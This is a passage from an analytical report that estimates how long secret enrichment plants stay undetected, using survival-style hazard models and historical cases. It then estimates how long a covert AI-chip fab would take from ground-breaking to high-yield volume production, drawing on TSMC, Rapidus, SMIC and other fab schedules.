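If the median detection time is six years instead of three, the chance that a plant is still hidden after five years rises from 31% to 56%.

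### Correcting for what the record leaves out

In four of the eight cases, either something other than foreign intelligence ended the secrecy or the public doesn't know when intelligence services identified the plant. Argentina announced Pilcaniyeu after five years, war interrupted Tarmiya after about four, and North Korea revealed the Yongbyon hall after one and a half. Statisticians call such cases censored because the true time to discovery is longer than the time observed, by an unknown amount. If the hazard (the rate of discovery) is constant, the standard correction is to estimate it by dividing the number of discoveries by the total time all the plants spent hidden.

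The eight projects spent a combined 37.5 years hidden, counting Libya at four and a half years and Kangson at sixteen. Five of them ended in discovery, if the public naming of Kangson counts as one. That gives h ≈ 0.13 and a median time to discovery of just over five years. Treating all eight endings as discoveries would lower the median to about three and a quarter years.

Kangson contributes sixteen of those 37.5 years, and its date is the least reliable. If American intelligence was already confident about the site in 2010, the median falls to about four years. Public dates generally make verifiers look slower than they were. If the median is three years by public dates, but intelligence services knew of each plant a year earlier, the true median is two years and h is 0.35.

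The calculation should also include abandoned programmes. If a programme stopped after three years, we know only that nobody found it in that time. Adding two such programmes to the eight cases raises the median detection time to about six years. This correction can be too large, though, because a government may stop when it fears it is about to be caught, in which case the abandoned programmes were the ones closest to discovery.

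Undiscovered plants are a harder problem. Suppose states started secret plants at a steady rate over twenty years, and the true median time to discovery was ten years. By the end, outsiders would know of 46% of the plants, and the median delay among those would be a little over four years. An analyst who studied the known cases would think verifiers found plants more than twice as fast as they did. The analyst cannot tell from the known cases how many others there are, and so has to assume a number and state it. Adding a single unknown plant that had been hidden for fifteen years to the eight cases would raise the median from about five years to more than seven.

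Five discoveries are also so few that the usual 95% confidence interval for the median runs from two and a half to sixteen years, and the calculation wrongly assumes that the cases are independent. Khan built Kahuta, and his network supplied Iran and Libya and probably helped North Korea, so one informant in the network could expose several customers. A state that built its plant without the network would not have run that risk.

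### When the hazard changes

The hazard also changes over the life of a project. Excavation may look like any other building work. Once the state orders specialised machines, its suppliers, shippers and banks know something about the project, and every new employee might talk. To allow for this, an analyst multiplies the hazard at each stage by the length of the stage, adds the results, and uses the sum in place of hT.

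For example, suppose h is 0.05 a year for the first 18 months and 0.4 a year after machines start to arrive. The median is still about three years, but verifiers find only 5% of plants in the first year, compared with 21% under a constant hazard of 0.23. Within seven years they find 90%, compared with 80%. Analysts who agree on the median could therefore still disagree widely about the chance of an early warning.

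Differences between plants have the opposite effect on long forecasts. Suppose half of plants are careless, with a hazard of 0.6 a year, and half are careful, with a hazard of 0.06. Verifiers would then find 60% of them within five years. An analyst who fitted a constant hazard to that result would expect verifiers to find 84% within ten years, but they would find only 72%, because nearly all the plants still hidden after five years are careful ones.

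### How much "no known failures" shows

Verifiers have better tools now than when they missed Tarmiya, so the old cases may understate what they can do. Baker compared two generations of IAEA safeguards. Under the older agreements, inspectors checked declared nuclear material and could do little to follow up suspicions about anything else. They missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. After the Iraqi case, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states report more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Baker found no known major failure of the older agreements and the protocol combined.

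But Baker also calls the protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, because no state is known to have tried to build or run a hidden enrichment plant or similar facility while applying it. Fordow doesn't count, since Iran had stopped applying the protocol in early 2006, before work there resumed. The closest case to a test was also in Iran, where inspectors sampled three suspected sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. It is unclear how long after the activity the inspectors took the samples.

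A clean record would be weak evidence even if a few states had cheated. Let m be the chance that the system misses a hidden plant, r the chance that a missed plant has since come to light in some other way, and k the number of attempts. The chance of seeing no known failure is then

P(no known failure) = (1 − mr)^k

Suppose there have been two attempts to hide a plant, and that a missed plant has a 30% chance of having come to light since. A system that misses half of all hidden plants would still have a clean record 72% of the time, compared with 97% for a system that misses 5%. A clean record is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the better system, and if there had been no attempts, it would be equally likely under both.

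The lack of attempts may be partly a success of the protocol, because some states probably expect to be caught. But states can decline the protocol, and a government that plans to cheat has good reason to do so. The IAEA can also be slow to reach a conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few bomb programmes remain secret: states want the deterrence and prestige of a known weapon, and new governments sometimes reveal what their predecessors did. The first reason applies much more to finished weapons than to a plant in a programme that has yet to build any, and even Israel and South Africa were slow to announce their weapons.

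The record of the monitoring network for nuclear tests is a fairer measure of detection. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests, which the government also announced. However, an underground explosion shakes the ground over a great distance, unlike a centrifuge hall.

### The case that small plants cannot be found

R. Scott Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled imports. Kemp, a former science adviser at the US State Department, drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on previously secret American and British government studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. He also thought the properties of centrifuges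 make a secret programme "enormously difficult" to detect.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's description of a plant that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build for as little as $20 million. It would fit in a school cafeteria and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, by contrast, covered 44 acres under one roof and employed about 12,000 people at its peak.

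Satellites would be of limited use against such a plant. Images sharp enough to show objects a metre across let analysts pick out the production areas at Kahuta and estimate their scale, but *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* notes that analysts need another source to tell them roughly where to look. Air sampling would hardly help either. The National Academies describe a 1999 study by an IAEA group, which estimated that a centrifuge plant making 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it into the environment. Even if the plant released a full gram, 26 sampling stations would reliably cover only a tiny fraction of a million square kilometres in the Middle East. The same number of stations would have a high probability of detecting a plant that separates plutonium, because such plants release krypton gas that is detectable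 more than 100 km downwind.

If Kemp is right, the eight cases overstate the hazard of detection for the kind of plant he describes. Foreign purchases helped to expose Natanz, Kahuta and the Libyan programme, and a state that makes its own centrifuges leaves much less evidence of this kind.

The National Academies reply that a bomb programme needs uranium, chemical plants to convert it, workshops and people, as well as a centrifuge hall. They put the minimum at several hundred people, even for a state experienced in nuclear weapons, and any one of them could expose the programme. In the hazard model, if each person has a 0.05% chance a year of giving the secret away, 40 people produce a hazard of 0.02 a year and 400 produce 0.2. Those figures are invented, and people's willingness to talk will vary enormously between countries, but they show how Kemp and the National Academies can agree about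 the centrifuge hall and still disagree about the chance that the programme is discovered.

The National Academies also drew on history when they concluded in 2005 that a secret weapons programme would very likely be detected early. "In every known case", they wrote, American intelligence learned of a foreign weapons effort relatively early and well before there was a bomb. They added that the United States had identified key production facilities before those had produced a significant amount of material.

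That record is good, but it is better for detecting programmes than for finding plants. The National Academies list Argentina among the countries where the United States had early indications of weapons plans, yet American intelligence missed the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Five years after the National Academies wrote, North Korea, whose nuclear ambitions were already well known, itself revealed the hall at Yongbyon. The claim also covers only "known" cases, so it excludes any that were never discovered, which would count most against it. Kemp's argument is probably the better guide to a small plant built without imports, and the National Academies' to a programme with a large workforce and supply chain.

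### Errors about how far a programme has got

Even after intelligence services find a plant, they may misjudge when it will start producing. The United States identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese bomb test, but expected it to need three more years to start operating. The bomb used uranium from Lanzhou, so the estimate overstated the warning time.

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied such mistakes in *Misunderestimation*, a 2006 conference paper that they later developed into a 2014 journal article. They described how the United States had overestimated some programmes and underestimated others. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that, by Montgomery's count in 2010, the United States had overestimated nine of the sixteen countries it thought had pursued nuclear weapons. The nine included Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery thought existing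 policy had caused many of the errors by distorting analysts' conclusions. For instance, American warnings about North Korean enrichment had become more ominous as relations worsened in the early 2000s.

Any count of overestimates may shrink as more secrets come out. In the summer of 2010, Montgomery considered the warnings about North Korea's centrifuges dubious. A few months later, Hecker saw the centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. The hall was too new to prove that the earlier warnings were right, but a scholar judging the case today would hesitate to call them exaggerated.

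Other researchers have judged the record more favourably. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, calculated that British and American estimates of nuclear programmes were correct well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966 and found that nearly 80% of the testable ones were correct. Accuracy improved sharply in the 1960s as analysts learned from early failures.

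Montgomery and Bollfrass probably count different things. Montgomery scored countries that were already under suspicion, whereas Bollfrass scored individual estimates, which can include many easy ones. An intelligence service can score well on average by correctly reporting every year that a country has no bomb, and still miss the preparations that matter. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* gives a British example. In 1969 the Joint Intelligence Committee thought India unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years and promised ministers at least six months' warning of a test, though it allowed that India might conceal preparations for a simple demonstration. The committee gave no such warning before India exploded its first device in May 1974.

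Bollfrass also found that intelligence was better where inspections were stricter, but that estimates were usually less accurate for programmes that imported heavily. This is surprising, because purchases did so much to expose Kahuta and Libya. One explanation is that a suspicious order can reveal that a project exists without showing how well it is going. Similarly, Miller argued in separate work that civilian nuclear energy makes a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected, while Bollfrass found that agencies were more likely to mischaracterise countries that produced nuclear energy. In an estimate of L, such evidence should raise the hazard of discovery and widen the range of possible output dates.

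### Simulating better concealment and better detection

These records come from the past, and the technologies for concealment and detection are changing. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) simulates a ten-year race between technologies that help states hide weapons programmes, such as AI and 3D printing, and technologies that help others find them. The concealment index starts at 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while the detection index starts at 50 and improves in steps. The chance of catching an attempt depends on the gap between the two indices. Detection is nearly certain when its index is far ahead, the odds are about even when the two are level, and the chance never falls below 10%.

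Allison and Herzog also use a hazard rate, but for states attempting a secret programme rather than for others discovering one. They set it at 0.05 a year for the whole world. In some runs it rises as high as 0.20 once concealment is well ahead of detection, to represent states exploiting the opportunity. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years. "Ordinary" detection means two modest upgrades, and "improved" detection means three large ones, in years 1, 3 and 6.

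| Concealment technology doubles every | Ordinary detection | Improved detection | Ordinary, with opportunism | Improved, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 0.17 undetected attempts in the decade means a 16% chance of at least one, and an expected 1.44 means a 76% chance. Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well when concealment grows slowly or moderately, but that when it grows fastest, governments would do better to restrict the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

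The bottom row follows almost directly from the numbers Allison and Herzog chose. Concealment can rise to 120, but even improved detection stops at 82. By their equations, the upgrades delay when concealment overtakes detection by only about four months, from month 13 to month 17. For most of the decade after that, the chance of detection is at its 10% minimum with or without the upgrades. A higher ceiling for detection would change the result, and nobody knows what either ceiling should be. Allison and Herzog present the index as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast.

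Their starting assumptions also favour the verifiers. They based the detection curve for undeclared enrichment on the IAEA's target of a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion. As Baker notes, that target is for material taken from declared sites, where inspectors already know the building. At the start, with detection 30 points ahead, their formula makes discovery practically certain, which is hard to reconcile with Pilcaniyeu, Tarmiya and Yongbyon. They support the rate of attempts partly by counting secret programmes that came to light after 1991, which leaves out any that did not. If verifiers had found only half of all secret programmes, the true rate would be twice as high.

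One of their sensitivity results also needs correcting. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk under the fastest growth. In their equations, this change cuts the share of attempts that escape detection from 90% to 85%, so the risk falls by only about 6%.

The simulation records only whether each attempt escapes, not when it is discovered, so it cannot be used to estimate a detection lead time. But an analyst can account for the same worry in the hazard model by letting h fall over time. If h starts at 0.23 and shrinks by about a tenth each year as concealment improves, verifiers find 60% of plants within five years instead of 69%, and about 10% of plants are never found.

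## How long a new fab takes to reach good yields at volume

Companies build fabs openly and announce their dates, so B, the time from ground-breaking to useful output, is easier to estimate than the time to detection. C.C. Wei runs TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. He said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that, as a rule of thumb, a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. He was answering a question about Elon Musk's plan to make his own chips, so he had a commercial reason to sound discouraging, but TSMC's record mostly matches his estimate.

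"Volume" here means thousands of wafers a month, with few enough defects that a large share of the chips work. Companies usually announce volume production when the ramp begins, so a fab reaches full output well after the announced date.

### From bare ground to working wafers

*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) describes three phases in building a TSMC fab. Contractors first put up the shell (the foundations, steel frame and outer walls). They then fit out the cleanroom and the pipes and wiring that serve it. Finally, they connect the production machines, called tools. Engineers must then get the manufacturing process to work.

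| Stage | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Site and shell | Contractors dig, lay foundations and put up the frame and walls | 8 to 12 |
| Cleanroom | Contractors install filtered air, pure water, gases and power | 4 to 7 |
| Tool delivery and installation | Hundreds of machines or more arrive, and technicians connect and calibrate them | 8 to 10 |
| Process qualification and first working wafers | Engineers run test wafers until the circuits meet specification | 4 to 7 |
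| Yield improvement and volume production | Engineers remove sources of defects while the fab starts more wafers | 12 to 24 |

The first four rows add up to Wei's two to three years, and the last row is his one to two years. The times for the first four stages are approximate because the stages overlap. For example, technicians can install machines at one end of a cleanroom while builders finish the other.

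### Why a wafer takes months

A wafer takes roughly three to four months to process in a leading-edge fab. It goes through deposition, printing and etching once for every patterned layer. A common industry rule of thumb is one to one and a half days per layer, so a chip with 80 layers takes 80 to 120 days. The wafer spends much of that time queuing for machines, because it returns to the same kinds dozens of times.

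The long processing time slows learning, because some faults show up only when engineers test the finished circuits. If they change an etching recipe near the start of the sequence, they may wait three months to see whether it helped. Fabs speed this up by inspecting wafers along the way, running several experiments at once, and sending test wafers through only part of the sequence. But engineers still have to run wafers through the whole sequence to find out whether an early step causes trouble with a late one.

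Suppose a new line starts with one defect per square centimetre and has to get down to 0.1, and each full round of learning removes 30% of the remaining defects. The line needs about six and a half rounds, which take about 19 months at three months per round or 26 months at four.

DUV lithography makes the rounds longer. One EUV step replaces about four DUV steps, according to AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, and TSMC said it introduced EUV into its 6 nm process to improve yield and shorten cycle time. If a fab without EUV needed 30 extra passes through lithography and etching, each round would take 30 to 45 days longer by the rule of thumb.

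### TSMC's schedules

TSMC's Fab 18, in southern Taiwan, went from ground-breaking to volume production about as fast as any advanced fab does. TSMC (2018) held the ground-breaking ceremony on 26 January 2018 and planned to start volume production in early 2020. Cutress (2020) reports in *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)* that TSMC began installing more than 1,300 machines a year after the ceremony, and that this took eight months. TSMC says volume production of 5 nm chips began in the second quarter of 2020, which was 26 to 29 months after the ceremony. The real interval may be a little longer, because a reader commenting on Cutress's article said that a contractor had done a lot of work on the site before the ceremony.

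TSMC managed this partly because it did not have to develop the process in the new building. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* dates risk production, the first small runs on a new process, to March 2019. Technicians had started installing machines at Fab 18 only about two months earlier, so the early runs almost certainly came from TSMC's existing lines. A state without a working line would have to develop the process after its machines arrived.

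TSMC took much longer in Arizona. It broke ground on its first fab there in 2021 (Borecraft, *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses*, 2026) and began volume production about three and a half years later, in late 2024 (City of Phoenix, *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*). The fab was still ramping up in July 2026 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026).

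TSMC was already building its second Arizona fab in December 2022 and expected it to start production in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). The date slipped to 2028. In January 2026, Wei brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reported that this was still the target on 5 December 2026.

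The target is tight. Chen reported that machines would start moving in during the fourth quarter of 2026, which leaves 7 to 15 months to meet it. Fab 18 needed 14 to 17 months for the same stage. TSMC has made 3 nm chips in Taiwan since late 2022, so it may meet the target, but a slip into 2028 would not be surprising.

Construction is also slower in Arizona. TSMC broke ground on its third fab there around the end of April 2025, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025), and Chen puts the arrival of its machines in September 2027. That is 29 months after groundbreaking, compared with 12 months at Fab 18. TSMC broke ground on a fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 and has given no production date for it.

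TSMC and its partners began building their first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in April 2022. DIGITIMES's *Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing, Inc. (JASM)* (2026) gives its opening date as 24 February 2024. Volume production started late that year with good yield, according to the market research firm TrendForce. It took about 32 months to get from the start of construction to volume production, but the fab makes chips several generations behind the leading edge.

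TSMC's second Kumamoto fab was under construction by October 2025. TSMC first planned to make 6 nm and older chips there, then switched to 3 nm in February 2026. Japan's government approved the new plan in October, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). Production should begin in December 2028, with a first-stage capacity of 6,000 wafers a month instead of the 48,000 in the old plan.

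Some of TSMC's projects look much faster than this only because the count starts from an announcement. In April 2026 Wei said that a new 3 nm fab in Tainan would reach volume production in the first half of 2027. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reports that in October he announced another there for the first half of 2028. Nobody builds an advanced fab from bare ground in about a year, so at least the first must have been well under way when he mentioned it.

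### Rapidus, Samsung and Intel

Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese company founded in 2022, is the best public example of a newcomer trying to start at the leading edge. It has had a great deal of open help, including the basis of its 2 nm process from IBM and EUV machines bought from ASML.

Rapidus broke ground in Hokkaido in September 2023 and was running a pilot line by April 2025, 19 months later, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). Fab 18 took slightly longer, about 20 months, to finish installing its machines, but a pilot line needs far fewer of them. By July 2026 Rapidus had a 2 nm prototype but no customer committed to buying in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026).

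Production is proving harder. In November 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company could make working transistors but was having trouble combining them into working cells of SRAM, the fast memory built into nearly every processor. Without SRAM, Rapidus has no product. The company says it will still begin mass production between October 2027 and March 2028. But according to *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026), Nikkei Asia reported on 3 December 2026 that only Rapidus's standard chips would meet that date. Mass production of its chips for AI data centres will start in April 2028 at the earliest, at least 55 months after ground-breaking.

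Samsung's plant at Taylor, Texas, and Intel's in Ohio are late mostly for commercial reasons. Both companies started building in 2022. According to an older TrendForce report, Taylor slipped to 2025 for lack of a subsidy, and Ohio slipped from 2025 to the end of 2026. Samsung later postponed Taylor again, to 2026, and switched it to a 2 nm process, then signed Tesla as a major customer in July 2025. Intel announced in February 2025 that it would finish its first Ohio fab in 2030 and start running it in 2030 or 2031.

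A government making chips for its own use would not have to wait for customers, so the Ohio schedule is weak evidence of how fast a covert fab could progress.

| Fab | Process | Ground-breaking | Volume production | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, Taiwan | 5 nm | January 2018 | Second quarter of 2020 | 26 to 29 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | 12 to 28 nm | April 2022 | Late 2024 | About 32 |
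| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | By October 2025 | Planned for December 2028 | At least 38 |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | 2021 | Late 2024 | About 42 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | By December 2022 | Planned for second half of 2027 | At least 55 |
| Rapidus, AI chips | 2 nm | September 2023 | Planned for April 2028 or later | At least 55 |
| Samsung Taylor | 2 nm | 2022 | 2026, as planned in 2025 | About 50 |
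| Intel Ohio | Leading edge | September 2022 | 2030 or 2031, as planned in 2025 | About 90 to 110 |

### The average of 635 fabs

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a shorter figure from a much larger sample. It covers about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days, or 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest at 584 days, and Southeast Asia slowest at 781. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while China's fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. In China, 32 fabs that could each start at least 100,000 wafers a month averaged 655 days.

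An estimate of 22 months for B is far too short for a covert fab. VerWey's count stops at the start of production, before the yield ramp, and many of the 635 fabs made older chips that are easier to produce. VerWey also notes that foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own most of the advanced fabs in China, so the Chinese figures partly reflect Korean and Taiwanese skill.

The sample has a gap like the one in the enrichment record. It contains only fabs that had reached production by the end of 2020, so it omits every project that failed. One was HSMC in Wuhan, which hired a former head of research at TSMC and planned to make 7 nm chips. It ran out of money in 2020 and closed without producing any.

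A secret project avoids public permits, which can take 12 to 18 months for a large American fab, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. But much of that time comes before ground-breaking, so skipping permits mainly shortens the wait between the decision to build and the start of construction, and B doesn't count that wait.

### How defects become yield

The simplest estimate of yield assumes that defects land on a wafer at random and that any one of them ruins a chip. A chip of area A then has A·D defects on average, where D is the number of defects per unit of area. The chance that it has none is

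Y = exp(−A·D)

The main processor in Nvidia's H100 covers 8.14 cm². A phone processor covers about 1 cm².

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of a 4.07 cm² chip | Yield of an 8.14 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 44% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 1.7% | 0.03% |

AnandTech reported that TSMC's 5 nm process had 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square centimetre in 2020. Even with one of the best processes in the world, then, only 41% to 44% of chips the size of an H100 would have been free of defects. A fab with 0.5 defects per square centimetre could make phone chips profitably but would get almost no large AI chips.

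Designers can reduce these losses by including spare circuitry. An H100 processor contains 144 identical computing blocks, but Nvidia sells its main version with 132 switched on, so it can still sell a chip with a few bad blocks. Suppose 60% of defects fall in blocks that the maker can switch off, so that only the other 40% ruin a chip. The yield then rises from 1.7% to about 20% at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, and from 44% to 72% at 0.1.

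A maker can also build a large processor from several smaller chips, or chiplets. Grunewald and Phenicie (2023), in *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, list yield among the reasons for doing so. If four chiplets of about 2 cm² replace one 8.14 cm² chip, 36% of the chiplets work at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, compared with 1.7% of the large chips. The maker has to test the chiplets before putting them together, because four untested ones would all work only 1.7% of the time. Chiplets also need extra area to communicate, and some good ones are lost in packaging.

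The formula somewhat underestimates yield, because real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips free of defects. One standard correction for moderate clustering raises the 1.7% to about 8% but barely changes the 44%. The choice of formula therefore affects the estimate more for a new fab with a high defect rate than for a mature one.

### Copying a process and learning one

These calculations help explain Arizona's good early yields. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's Arizona business said yields there were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that TSMC had been making 4 nm chips in Taiwan for more than two years, so it transferred a process that already worked. Most of the early Arizona chips were also small, around 1 cm², while a fab in Taiwan was making Nvidia processors of nearly 8 cm². At the same defect density,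 a line that yields 90% on a 1 cm² chip would yield about 42% on one the size of an H100.

Even experienced chipmakers can have trouble starting a fab abroad. TSMC set up a joint venture called WaferTech in Washington state in 1996 and took four years to get operations there running normally.

Established firms have also struggled when they had to develop their own process. Grunewald and Phenicie date volume production at the 7 nm level to 2018 for TSMC and 2019 for Samsung, but not until 2021 for Intel. Samsung started making 5 nm chips in 2020, but in April 2026 *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) still described Samsung's yield problems at 5 nm and 4 nm as only "reportedly fixed". So copying a working line takes a year or two after the machines arrive, while developing one can take five years or more, even for a company with decades of experience.

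### What is known of SMIC's yields

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, offers the closest evidence for a state that cannot buy EUV machines. It sold a few small 7 nm chips from 2021 and reached volume production in 2023, five years after TSMC. It does not publish its yields, so the figures come from the press and from analysts:

- In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC's yields at 7 nm and 5 nm were less than a third of TSMC's.
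- In November 2024 Reuters put the yield of Huawei's newest AI processor, the Ascend 910C, at about 20%.
- In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei had raised this to nearly 40%, from about 20% a year earlier.
- In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, still called SMIC's 7 nm yields poor. They blamed an immature process, export controls and the large size of the Ascend chips.

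The reported improvement is plausible, but 40% probably overstates how clean SMIC's process had become. Each of the two processor chips in a 910C covers about 6.7 cm². In the simple formula, a 40% yield at that size means 0.14 defects per square centimetre, close to what TSMC achieved at 5 nm with EUV. Huawei more likely counts chips as good even when some faulty blocks are switched off, in which case the true defect density is considerably higher.

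SMIC has also had a reason to delay making large chips. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 58% of phone processors of 1.1 cm² would work, but only 3.5% of chips the size of an Ascend. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues say that SMIC gave AI chips a fairly small share of its advanced capacity because phone processors made better business sense. They expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, so poor yields have not stopped it from expanding. A government that wanted AI chips badly enough could accept yields that a company would not, and start more wafers to make up for the defective chips.

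Much less is known about 5 nm. In late 2025 Huawei began selling a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on a 5 nm-class process without EUV. The analysis firm TechInsights took the chip apart and found it less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm chips. It expected serious yield problems because the process uses so many DUV exposures. Yield figures for the process are mostly rumour, and a chip six times the size of a phone chip would be much harder to make at good yields.

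### What secrecy adds

A covert fab would be slower than an open one, though the public evidence is stronger for some parts of the delay than for others. The months in this table are added to the schedule of an experienced company building openly.

| Difference | Months added | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DUV in place of EUV at 7 nm | 0 to 6 | Good evidence |
| DUV in place of EUV at 5 nm | 12 to 36 | Evidence of difficulty; the months are a judgement |
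| Second-hand or domestic machines, or machines bought a few at a time | 3 to 18 | Some evidence |
| No open help from toolmakers | 3 to 12 | Indirect evidence |
| Fewer engineers, kept apart from colleagues elsewhere | 3 to 12 | Judgement |

TSMC's first 7 nm process used DUV without EUV and went into volume production in 2018, which is good evidence that a fab without EUV can get good yields at 7 nm if its engineers know how. SMIC has shown that 5 nm is also possible without EUV, but not that it can make large chips at that level with a reasonable yield. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues think ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine, can probably go beyond 7 nm if its owner ignores or subsidises the cost of slow production and low yield. A covert programme could ignore the cost, but low output would still delay it.

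Money can shorten the wait for machines. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It has also set up a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. Chinese firms have stockpiled years' worth of tools ahead of new export controls, and a state that did the same before signing an agreement could start with a large stock of them. If it relied on copies instead, its engineers would have to debug the machines and the process at the same time, without knowing which had caused a wafer to fail.

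Toolmakers' engineers install the machines, keep them running and teach fab staff how to use them. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, caught up quickly partly because American and Japanese toolmakers taught it individual manufacturing steps, according to Patel and colleagues. American rules forced many of these engineers out of advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, but SMIC still reached volume production at 7 nm the following year. Losing this help is a handicap, but a fab whose staff already have years of training can still reach volume production.

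Good yields also depend on ordinary supplies. At TSMC's Arizona fab, a fault at an outside gas plant sent impure gas into the production line and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. A covert fab would have to make its own gases and chemicals or divert them from elsewhere, and would have fewer chances to replace a bad batch.

The allowance for staff is the least certain. TSMC expected Fab 18 to provide 4,000 jobs. To build in Arizona, it brought over construction firms that had worked with it in Taiwan for a decade. A state could move people from its legal fabs, but secrecy would limit how many it could take and whom they could ask for advice. No public case shows how many months this would add.

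Adding up all the maximum delays would count some time twice. For example, engineers can work on the first machines while others are still on the way, and a shortage of staff matters less while there are few machines to operate.

### Whether AI shortens the ramp

Chipmakers have used machine learning for years to classify defects and adjust their machines, so past schedules already include some of the benefit. Newer AI systems may help more by searching measurements from every step for the cause of a fault, or by choosing better experiments. Public schedules have not clearly shortened so far. Wei still quoted one to two years for the ramp in April 2026 and said there were "no shortcuts". Rapidus designed its fab around AI, processing wafers one at a time to get results sooner and collect more data, but it is still having trouble with SRAM.

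Neither example is conclusive, because Wei sells the capacity that others would be trying to replace, and Rapidus might be even further behind without AI. In the learning model above, suppose AI helps engineers remove 45% of the remaining defects per round instead of 30%. The line then needs just under four rounds instead of six and a half, and at three months a round the ramp falls from 19 months to about 12. Each wafer still takes months to process, however, and AI cannot speed up the pouring of concrete. An estimate for a fab that starts in 2030 should therefore allow for a faster ramp, mainly by lowering the bottom of the range.

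### Low, middle and high estimates

These estimates run from ground-breaking to volume production at a covert fab that makes AI chips.

| Stage, in months | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site, shell and cleanroom | 14 | 20 | 30 |
| Tool delivery and installation | 9 | 14 | 24 |
| Process qualification and first working wafers | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Yield improvement to volume | 8 | 18 | 39 |
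| **Total** | **36 (3 years)** | **60 (5 years)** | **108 (9 years)** |

In the low case, a company that already makes 7 nm chips copies its own line, with the machines in storage before construction starts. This still takes seven to ten months longer than Fab 18 did. In the middle case, a similar company has to wait for some of its machines, uses domestic copies for others and is short of experienced staff. In the high case, a state has no working process to copy, or tries to make large 5 nm chips without EUV. The high case is nine years, longer than the four and a half or more that Rapidus expects to need, because Rapidus has EUV machines and IBM's help. Rapidus's dates may also slip again.

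The totals are judgements based on the open schedules. A successful covert fab would have perhaps a one-in-ten chance of beating the low figure, and the same chance of taking longer than the high one. Some projects would fail altogether, as HSMC did, and the high figure excludes them. The low and middle cases are the ones to plan for with a state like China, which already has advanced fabs of its own.

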